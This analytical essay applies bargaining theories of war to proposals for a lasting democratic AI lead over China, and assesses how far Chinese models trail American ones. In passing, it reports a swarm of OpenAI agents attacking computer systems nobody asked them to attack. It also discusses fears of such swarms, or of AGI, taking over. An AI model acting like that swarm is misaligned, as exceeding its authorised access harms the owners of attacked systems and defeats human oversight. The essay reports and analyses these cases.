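Wohlforth, and Organski before him, expected peace when one state is far ahead of the rest. Balance-of-power theorists such as Hans Morgenthau and John Mearsheimer expect the opposite, because rivals of equal strength restrain each other and a state without an equal is free to press its demands. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, argues that each school emphasizes one of two competing effects. As a state becomes weaker, it is more likely to accept any given demand, since it would probably lose a war, and this makes war less likely. But its rival knows this and demands more, which makes war more likely. The overall risk of war depends on which effect is larger.

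### War as a failed bargain

Both effects concern the demands states make of each other before they fight. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that both sides lose lives and resources in a war. Whatever division of territory a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that division beforehand. To explain a war between rational governments, one has to show why they could not reach such an agreement.

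Fearon gives the example of two people who can split $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, both prefer peace when that side's share is between *p* minus its own cost of war and *p* plus the other side's cost. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, whatever *p* is, so very unequal rivals have as much room for a bargain as equal ones.

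Fearon finds two main reasons why states miss these bargains. First, each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to exaggerate both. If both people in the example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80 and no split could satisfy both. Second, there is the commitment problem, in which a suitable bargain exists but one side will later have reason to break it.

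He also considers whether states go to war because they cannot divide what they both want, such as a throne, but finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that such disputes are really commitment problems. Two states could draw lots for the throne, with the same odds of winning as in a war but without the fighting, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

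### When power and the settlement do not match

A power gap is dangerous when the trailing side's share of what is at stake differs too much from its chance of winning a war. Suppose, for illustration, that a prize is worth 1, and the trailing side holds a share *q* of it while the leader holds the rest. The trailing side would win a war with probability *p*, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth *p* − 0.1 to the trailing side, so it gains by fighting only if *p* − 0.1 is more than *q*. The leader gains only if *q* is more than *p* + 0.1. Neither side gains by fighting while *p* and *q* differ by at most 0.1.

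| *p* | *q* | Trailing side: war / peace | Leader: war / peace | Who gains by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.9 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.5 | The leader |

The even balance in the first row and the large gap in the second are both peaceful because each side already holds about what it would get from a war. The third row has the same power gap as the second, but the trailing side still holds half of the prize, so the leader would gain 0.3 by attacking. If the numbers were reversed, with *p* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.1, the trailing side would gain by attacking, which would make it the dissatisfied challenger described in power transition theory.

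Even in the third row, the two sides could avoid war. The trailing side could give up 0.3 and keep 0.2, and fighting would then leave the leader no better off. But the trailing side may not know how much damage the leader expects to suffer in a war, so it may concede too little.

Powell's 1996 model includes this uncertainty. Two states take turns proposing a division, and either can attack instead of answering. Each knows its own cost of war but believes the other's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If *d* is the difference between *p* and *q*, the chance of war is *d* − *d*² until *d* reaches one half, and 25 percent beyond that. The chance of war for the three rows of the table is 0, 0 and 24 percent.

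The 24 percent reflects different choices the trailing side might make, depending on its cost of war. If its cost is below 0.2, it does best to concede nothing and accept a 40 percent chance of attack. If its cost is 0.5, it does best to let the leader's share rise from 0.5 to 0.65, which cuts the chance to 25 percent. These percentages can't be used to estimate the risk of actual wars, because they depend on the range of costs Powell assumed. His central result is that the risk of war is lowest when the division of benefits matches the division of power. This holds whatever the two sides believe about each other's costs, as long as neither likes gambling for its own sake.

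Other models produce different results. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman found that war becomes less likely as power becomes more unequal, but the version of their model that produced this result fixes the size of each state's demand in advance, which removes the second of the two effects. In an earlier model by Fearon, one state presents the other with an accomplished fact that it must accept or fight over, and the distribution of power does not affect the likelihood of war. That model suits a sudden seizure of territory, but Powell's assumption that stronger states demand more seems better suited to a long rivalry between great powers, which have time to revise their demands.

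If Powell is right, neither an even balance nor a large power gap is safe in itself. A change that strengthened China, including the theft of American AI, could raise the risk of war if China now holds less than it could win by fighting, or lower the risk if it holds more. It is hard to judge which is the case, because the current division of benefits between China and the United States includes things such as Taiwan's status and military access to the western Pacific, which can't be measured in a common unit.

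A matching settlement can also fail if striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two equal states each hold half of the prize, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. After subtracting war costs of 0.1, attacking is worth 0.55, more than the 0.5 each already has. In Fearon's version, no peaceful division is secure once the advantage of attacking over defending exceeds the two sides' combined costs. He thinks real first-strike advantages are rarely so large, and that they mostly make other causes of war worse by leaving less room for a bargain.

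### When the gap is about to widen

In Powell's 1996 model, the distribution of power is fixed, but much of the concern about AI is that a lead could grow quickly. Fearon's account of preventive war covers this case. The numbers in the example below are again illustrative.

The prize now yields a benefit of 1 in each of ten equal periods, and both sides value later periods as much as the present one. The trailing side would win a war with probability 0.4 today, but only 0.1 from the next period onwards. A war decides who holds the prize for all the remaining periods and reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in each of them.

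If the trailing side fights today, it can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 in each of the ten periods, or 3.0 in total. If it waits, a later war will be worth nothing to it (0.1 − 0.1 = 0), so the leader will no longer have to offer it anything. The leader could hand over the whole prize today, but that is worth only 1.0, so the trailing side does better to fight now, even though it will probably lose. It would lose this motive only if it were also guaranteed another 2.0 over the nine later periods, or about 0.22 in each.

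The leader cannot make that guarantee credible by itself. Powell (2006) asks how much a state that is growing stronger could promise without later preferring war to keeping its word. In this example, a later war would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period to the leader, so it could never credibly promise more than 0.2. That would bring the trailing side's total to 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, short of the 3.0 it expects from war. Something other than the leader's own interest would have to secure the remaining amount, about 0.02 per period.

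Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could get by fighting. Here the value of war to the leader rises from 5.0 today to 7.2 in the next period. That shift of 2.2 exceeds today's surplus, which is 10 − 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0.

The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose that the trailing side's chance of winning falls to 0.1 in steps of 0.05 instead of all at once. The leader can then keep the peace by giving the trailing side 0.75 of the prize in the first period, 0.65 in the second, and so on down to 0.25 in the sixth. These shares add up to 3.0, the same as the expected value of war, and at each step the trailing side is still strong enough to make the leader hand over the next one. The two sides end up as unequal as they would after a sudden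 shift, but they have had time to adjust. A peaceful settlement would be much harder to reach if an AI lead gave the United States overwhelming power within a year or two than if it did so over several decades.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because Russia's army was growing. Even if Russia had wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think that this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

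A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let others make gains too, which gave the others less reason to attack.

Better information does not solve a commitment problem and may bring war closer. Powell points out that in the 1930s Britain and France made larger and larger concessions while they were unsure what would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, the British government became more confident that it knew what he wanted and would rather fight than give it to him.

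Powell also gives a reason for war that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a government may come to think that one war would be cheaper than paying indefinitely. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state about the Soviet Union. He apparently thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but worried that the cost of doing so forever would drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. A large power gap that one side can maintain only at great expense may therefore be less stable than it looks.

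### What happened between pairs of states

The statistical evidence was already contradictory when Powell reviewed it in 1996. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss found an even balance of power to be more peaceful, while Woosang Kim and William Moul found the reverse. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey found that an even balance was safer in the nineteenth century and a large gap was safer in the twentieth. Edward Mansfield found that the risk of war was lowest when power was distributed either very evenly or very unevenly, and two other studies showed no significant relationship.

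Powell suggested that the studies disagreed partly because they left out the settlement. If researchers compare only how strong states are, they put the second and third rows of the table above in the same category, although only one of them is dangerous. The omission is likely to bias estimates, not just add noise, because states that have been strong for a long time usually hold more. But Powell had no good way to measure how much a state values the status quo, so his explanation for the conflicting results is plausible but not demonstrated.

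One of the best-known studies of pairs is Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, which examined the onset of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Bremer tested seven suspected causes together and listed the conditions that make a pair prone to war, from most to least important:

1. The two states are neighbours.
2. They are not allied.
3. They lack more advanced economies.
4. They are not democracies.
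5. Neither is overwhelmingly stronger than the other.
6. At least one is a major power.

This supports the view that a very large gap reduces the risk of war, but four other conditions matter more, and a ranking does not show how much a large gap lowers the risk. The United States and China have never been neighbours, so they lack the most dangerous condition on the list regardless of the gap in power.

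Later work separated the power gap between two states from their strength. *Regions of War and Peace* (2002), by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, studied Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, and found that parity and dissatisfaction with the status quo are both associated with war. The risk increased more in some regions than in others, which Lemke thinks is probably due to their different levels of development. His result is closer to Powell's model than Bremer's is, because Lemke treats satisfaction as a separate cause.

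Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, compared conflict between two states to gravity, which increases with the size of two bodies and decreases with the distance between them. He argued that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor identified in studies of pairs of states, and that most of those studies had not accounted for size properly. Unequal pairs seemed less prone to conflict than equal ones, but more powerful states were also more prone to conflict.

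Balance-of-power theory and power transition theory disagree about strength as well as parity. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online course text, balance-of-power theory predicts that stronger states fight more, while power transition theory predicts this of weaker, rising ones. Hegre's evidence supports power transition theory on parity and balance-of-power theory on strength. When a leader widens the gap by growing stronger, the wider gap therefore lowers the risk of conflict, but the leader's added strength raises it. If the trailing side grows stronger, the narrower gap and the added strength both raise the risk. However, Hegre studied militarized conflicts, which usually include threats and clashes that stop far short of war.

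A newer study, *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, notes that scholars still disagree about whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarized disputes. It argues that earlier work missed the relationship because it left out the loss-of-strength gradient, the tendency of a state's power to weaken with distance from home. The gradient could matter a great deal for the United States and China, because American forces may be much stronger worldwide but close to parity with China's near Taiwan, where a war would be most likely to start. A study that used only national totals would then misclassify the two countries as a case of preponderance.

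The usual measure of national power, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a state's share of the world's population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and military personnel. Better AI would affect the index only indirectly, for example by increasing energy use, so studies that use it cannot show how an AI lead affects the risk of war.

### Why pairs do not settle the question for whole systems

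A world with one dominant state would not necessarily have fewer wars, even if unequal pairs of states fight less. Suppose that one state has six units of power and four others have one each. Of the ten pairs, four are very unequal and six are equal. If equal pairs are more likely to fight, most pairs in this unipolar world are still at higher risk of war. Whether they fight may depend on whether the leader protects or restrains them, as Wohlforth argued, but a study that treats each pair separately cannot show this effect.

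Other states also affect whether a pair of states goes to war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 after a quarrel that began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. A weaker state may be safe because it has a strong ally, and a stronger one may hold back because it expects others to unite against it. Powell calls the restriction to two states the most significant limitation of his 1996 model because it leaves out the coalitions that might block a bid for dominance.

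Records of wars can also make a large gap look safer than it is. In the third row of the table, the trailing side could avoid war by giving up more than half of what it held. In a dataset of wars, that would appear as peace, the same as the second row, where nobody had to give up anything.

Directly studying whole systems avoids some of these problems but leaves far fewer cases to compare. Monteiro had only one unipolar period to study, with four wars. Bremer's data on pairs of states end in 1965, a quarter of a century before that period began, and only the last twenty years they cover fall in the nuclear age.

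## What do proposals for a lasting democratic lead in AI ask for?

A government that leads in AI could negotiate from strength while its lead lasts, and accept that others will eventually catch up. It could instead try to stay ahead permanently, or use its lead to establish values or forms of government that nobody could later dislodge. People who call for a democratic lead often move between these aims. A rival would find some of them much easier to accept than others, because it can bargain with a government that is ahead for now but has little reason to bargain with one that wants it gone.

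### Two proposals from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of human experts was plausible by 2027 and would soon help to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the US government to lead a national project to build it, with help from close allies and much tighter security against Chinese spies. He thought a lead of a year or two, but not one of a month or two, would give the project time to deal with safety problems. Under his plan, once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on building superintelligence.

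Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, crediting the name to RAND. The essay is about "powerful AI", which he defines as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. A coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in such systems, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

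The coalition would then use AI to build robust military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy, which he calls the carrot. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted the offer, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually be better off if they stopped competing and accepted it too.

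Amodei thought the coalition might, if everything went well, turn its superiority into a durable advantage and create an "eternal 1991". He was referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when many people believed liberal democracy had won for good. He also hoped democracies could use better AI to get uncensored information into autocracies and give dissidents tools that their governments could not block. The strategy requires only a temporary lead, but in its best outcome the lead becomes permanent and also changes how other countries are governed.

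### Proposals since 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration aimed for global dominance in AI but did not say how far ahead the United States needed to be. It wanted to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and power plants, and enforce chip export controls more strictly. It also planned to sell American chips, models and software as a package to countries that joined an American AI alliance, whether or not they were democracies. Anthropic had lobbied for parts of this. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* that the company had asked the White House for tighter chip controls, better security at AI laboratories and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027.

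The administration has been less strict in practice than its plan suggests. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, published in September 2026, the administration still restricts the most advanced chips but has been willing to sell China some powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H200. It has also refrained from sanctioning Chinese companies that systematically distilled American models. One reason is that Beijing could respond by cutting off rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

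Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), put more emphasis on safety. He wanted the United States to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to China. He thought this would slow China down for a few years, and that democracies could use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. He also wanted them to use AI to defend countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan, and to contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression.

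Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the most specific target. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they act soon. The company wants governments to stop chip smuggling, close the loophole that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips in foreign data centres, and punish unauthorized distillation. It also wants them to promote American AI abroad before cheaper Chinese systems become established there. In the paper's favourable scenario, the lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. In the unfavourable one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by putting them to use faster.

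In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* returned to the idea of a coalition. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another with AI, and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed outside.

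In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every leading AI company, with access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But he wanted the United States to keep its lead, and NDTV reports that he thought this lead should be "as large as possible".

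President Trump rejected the slowdown but not the aim of staying ahead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". He called efforts to get his administration to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

| Proposal | Goal | Lead sought | Main means | Offer to outsiders | End state |
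|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) | Build superintelligence first | A year or two | Government project, tight security | Peaceful benefits and non-interference | A deal that limits who builds superintelligence |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | Democracies set the terms for powerful AI | A clear lead, perhaps temporary | Fast development, chip denial, military superiority | Benefits for countries that support the coalition | Ideally an "eternal 1991" |
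| US AI Action Plan (July 2025) | American dominance | No figure | Less regulation, more data centres, export controls | American chips and models for countries in its alliance | Continued dominance |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Prevent AI-powered dictatorship | Enough to be careful and still win | No chip sales to China, AI for democratic defence | Help for democracies under attack | Contained autocracies and a taboo on AI repression |
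| *2028* (May 2026) | Democracies set the rules for AI | 12 to 24 months | Chip controls, measures against distillation, exports | American AI, and safety talks with China | A lead that keeps growing |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) | A global coalition led by democracies | No figure | Shared supply chain, mutual defence | Membership for countries that meet the standards | Everyone joins, or the coalition contains the rest |
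| *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) | Time to make AI safe | As large as possible | Outside evaluators, agreed limits on pace, chip controls | Coordination with autocracies where possible | Slower, safer progress |

Anthropic stands to profit from much of what it recommends. Chinese developers often undercut its prices, and it is asking governments to limit those developers' access to chips, stop them from copying its models and promote American AI abroad. The Decoder notes that Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026, the same month Amodei published his coalition plan. Quartz read *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly a pitch for Anthropic as the only company voicing concern. These interests don't make the arguments wrong. Some of the recommendations would also constrain Anthropic, such as Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block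 dangerous models. Companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia, for example, opposes stronger chip controls and makes the chips those controls would restrict.

### What would it mean to lock in a lead?

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is how far behind China would be, not how long the lead would last. In its favourable scenario, China matches the best American models of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. How much this gap matters depends on how fast AI is improving. For illustration, if some useful ability of AI systems doubles every six months, a 12-month lead makes the leader's systems four times as capable, and a 24-month lead makes them sixteen times as capable. If the ability doubles every three months, a 12-month lead is enough to make them sixteen times as capable. If progress stops, the trailing side catches up within 12 to 24 months.

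A country's lead in AI shrinks if it slows down alone. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and delays its next models by 12 months to make them safer. If China carries on as before, the lead falls to six months. In May 2026, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two" before AI became critically dangerous. A delay of that length would erase a lead of several months unless China slowed down too, either because it lacked chips or because it agreed to. Amodei is counting on both, although trying to deny China chips could make an agreement harder to reach.

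Anthropic sometimes describes a temporary lead that would be used to bargain. *2028* calls for a "near-term lead", rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. But the paper's favourable scenario is closer to a permanent lead. In it, more computing power lets American companies run more experiments and find better algorithms, and their better models help build the next generation. The lead also attracts partners, which enlarges the market for American AI and strengthens the coalition. If the cycle works as described, the lead will not end on its own, and Anthropic does not name a point at which democracies should let it end.

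This makes the lead harder to use as a bargaining chip, because a leader that keeps growing stronger faces the commitment problem. Aschenbrenner's deal has the same weakness, since China would have to give up its own superintelligence in return for a promise of non-interference that it could no longer enforce.

Amodei wants a lead mainly because he fears a different kind of lock-in, in which AI makes a dictatorship permanent. A dictator today needs soldiers, police and censors, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems could do the same work without refusing. A stable peace between equally strong powers would not be enough for Amodei, because he worries that each could use AI to repress its own people, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, even if none could conquer the others.

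The obvious remedy is to change how autocracies govern, which could turn a democratic lead into a threat to the survival of other regimes. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* interprets the entente as a plan to use AI to defeat censorship and so help make autocracies democratic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that powerful AI may leave democracy as the only acceptable form of government. His coalition plan is milder and leaves each member full authority over its own affairs, though members must reject AI-powered repression. The Chinese government could not be sure from these essays whether the United States wanted better terms or a different government in China.

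### Do the proposals meet Wohlforth's conditions?

Wohlforth's leader is ahead in every element of power, stays involved in other regions and is content with the existing settlement. Supporters of a democratic lead mostly expect AI alone to meet the first condition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei predicts that AI will be the main source of military and economic power. He imagines 100 million AI "geniuses", with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, and so on, and thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Aschenbrenner's proposal also depends on AI becoming this powerful.

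Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he shows it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics would stop mattering. Anthropic partly accepts the point in its paper *2028*, which treats domestic adoption, global distribution and political stability as separate parts of the competition. The AI Action Plan covers energy and data centres as well as models. These proposals are closer to the broad lead Wohlforth had in mind, but harder to carry out, because the United States would have to stay ahead in areas where China is strong.

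Nuclear weapons are an even bigger obstacle to turning an AI lead into preponderance. Amodei doubts that they would deter a country with powerful AI, which might find and destroy submarines or attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He therefore argues that democracies cannot rely on their own arsenals if China gets ahead. But the same doubt applies to China's arsenal if the United States leads. If American AI could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would be as exposed as Monteiro's minor powers; otherwise, the lead would be much less decisive than the proposals assume.

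Most proposals also expect the leader to stay involved abroad. The coalition plan goes furthest, with mutual defence and shared intelligence, while the AI Action Plan mainly offers products. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, every leading AI developer is in the United States, so other democracies would depend on American companies and the American government. That dependence has already caused trouble. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days. An AI supply that Washington can interrupt is weaker protection than the alliances Wohlforth had in mind.

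None of the proposals fully meets the remaining condition, that the leader be content with the existing settlement. Aschenbrenner comes closest, because he would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but only after China gave up the contest for superintelligence. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and his entente would keep drawing countries away from its adversaries. Monteiro would call this offensive dominance. *2028* expresses a hope for peaceful relations with China, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls for coordination with it, but both would still restrict its supply of chips. A large lead pursued in this way may have other benefits, but Wohlforth's theory gives little reason to expect it to bring peace.

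### Would the winner control its own AI?

The proposals so far assume that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disputes this in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that the entente would almost guarantee that China pursued the same strategy, and that both sides would then neglect safety to go faster. He expects one of them to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either one finishes and the AI takes over.

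Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing medicines. Each country would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for drugs and aircraft, and would not allow AGI until its developers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. He thinks the United States and China would each do this out of self-interest, without a treaty, and would then have reason to press other countries to follow.

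Amodei replies to such arguments in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks people who consider a takeover inevitable are mistaking a vague theory about incentives for proof. The theory assumes that an AI system single-mindedly pursues one goal, but Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training data. He does accept that models are unpredictable and that some could become dangerous. He also argues that a halt would not work, because if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

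Tegmark's conclusion holds only if the risk of losing control is worse than the risk of a rival's dominance, and governments in both countries see it that way. If Chinese leaders thought they had a good chance of controlling AGI, self-interest would not necessarily lead them to pause. Amodei's answer on enforcement is therefore his stronger one. He has moved closer to Tegmark on the technical risk. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was arguing that companies had to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the internet. But he still wants development to continue under supervision, while Tegmark would stop work on AGI until its developers could show that it was safe.

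Others would give up the lead in exchange for a slowdown that both sides could verify. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a US–China deal proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The two countries would ban rapid, AI-driven improvement of AI, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. They would publish what happened in the data centres that trained the most advanced models, and let companies in several countries reach similar abilities. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since signing it. The plan relies on rough parity and verification, which is almost the opposite of Amodei's entente and its reliance on a lead. Both governments would also have to trust the inspections and kill switches for the plan to work.

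### Could a democracy misuse its lead at home?

A democracy with overwhelming AI could also use it against its own citizens. Amodei ranks democracies second among the actors most likely to use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. Soldiers and officials in a democracy may refuse an illegal order, but he argues, as he does for dictatorships, that a small group with a drone army would not need their cooperation. He adds that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that would prevent this.

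Current Affairs, an American political magazine, thinks he still underestimates the problem. It rejects his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and accuses him of arming a US government that had just invaded another country. Kumari reports a related worry from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who thinks the two main dangers of AI are losing control of it and one person or company having too much power.

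Amodei's reply is that democracies have to arm themselves with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but that they should do so within limits. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and propaganda entirely. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he adds several legal safeguards:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an off switch held by judges.
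- Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against their own people.
- Agencies could no longer buy personal data in bulk to get around privacy law.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have access to AI as capable as the government's.

These rules would address the most obvious abuses, but legislators would have to pass them before the government gained the power they are meant to limit. Amodei warns that AI can go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years it may take Congress to act. The coalition he proposes would require similar safeguards of its members and could threaten to cut off a small country that ignored them, but it could hardly do the same to the United States, which would supply most of the AI.

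## How large is the democratic AI lead, and could it last?

By most tests, the best Chinese AI models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Reaching Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead therefore means enlarging the lead as well as protecting it. The company expects this to be possible because democracies have far more computing power, and because better AI will help them build the next generation of models.

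### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most direct comparison comes from the research organization Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Since 2023, American developers have built every model that set a new record on the index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Much of the newer evidence concerns open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries, because although the strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, some American companies also publish weights and some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed. Neither comparison includes models that companies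 use internally before release. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap is larger than the public one.

Government testers have found similar lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier in a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

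The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests general ability. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it. In an earlier test, CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

The size of the lead became less clear in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat several leading American models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and trailed only the two newest. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found a wide gap in hacking ability. On average, Kimi K3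 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also never ran its own code on the target in 41 tests of exploit writing, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

Rankings from later in the year differ just as much. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that in early October the best Chinese model was only 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one 65. That is a gap of 28 percent. The two rankings use different tasks, and American companies had released stronger models between the two dates.

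Even on a single index, a gap in scores is hard to convert into months. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right because the frontier moves in jumps. A new American model widens the gap in points on the day of its release, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without a Chinese model to match it. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly.

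### How much does the lead in computing power matter?

Anthropic cites two unattributed estimates of the American advantage in compute. In the first, Huawei's planned chips provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In the second, if the United States tightens its restrictions, it has roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The first estimate compares only two companies' new chips. Including the chips that Google and Amazon design would widen the gap, while including the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own, rent abroad or buy from smugglers would narrow it. Huawei's share could halve even while its output grew, if Nvidia's output more than doubled. The second estimate is closer to what matters for AI development, but it describes a policy the United States had not yet adopted.

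Other figures also show a large lead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States had 75 percent of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centres as Chinese ones that year, so the ratio has probably risen. Rhodium Group also finds that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, has more than 11 times the advanced manufacturing capacity of Huawei and its partner SMIC. Unlike Anthropic's figure of 11, this one counts factory capacity, much of which is used to make chips for phones and other devices.

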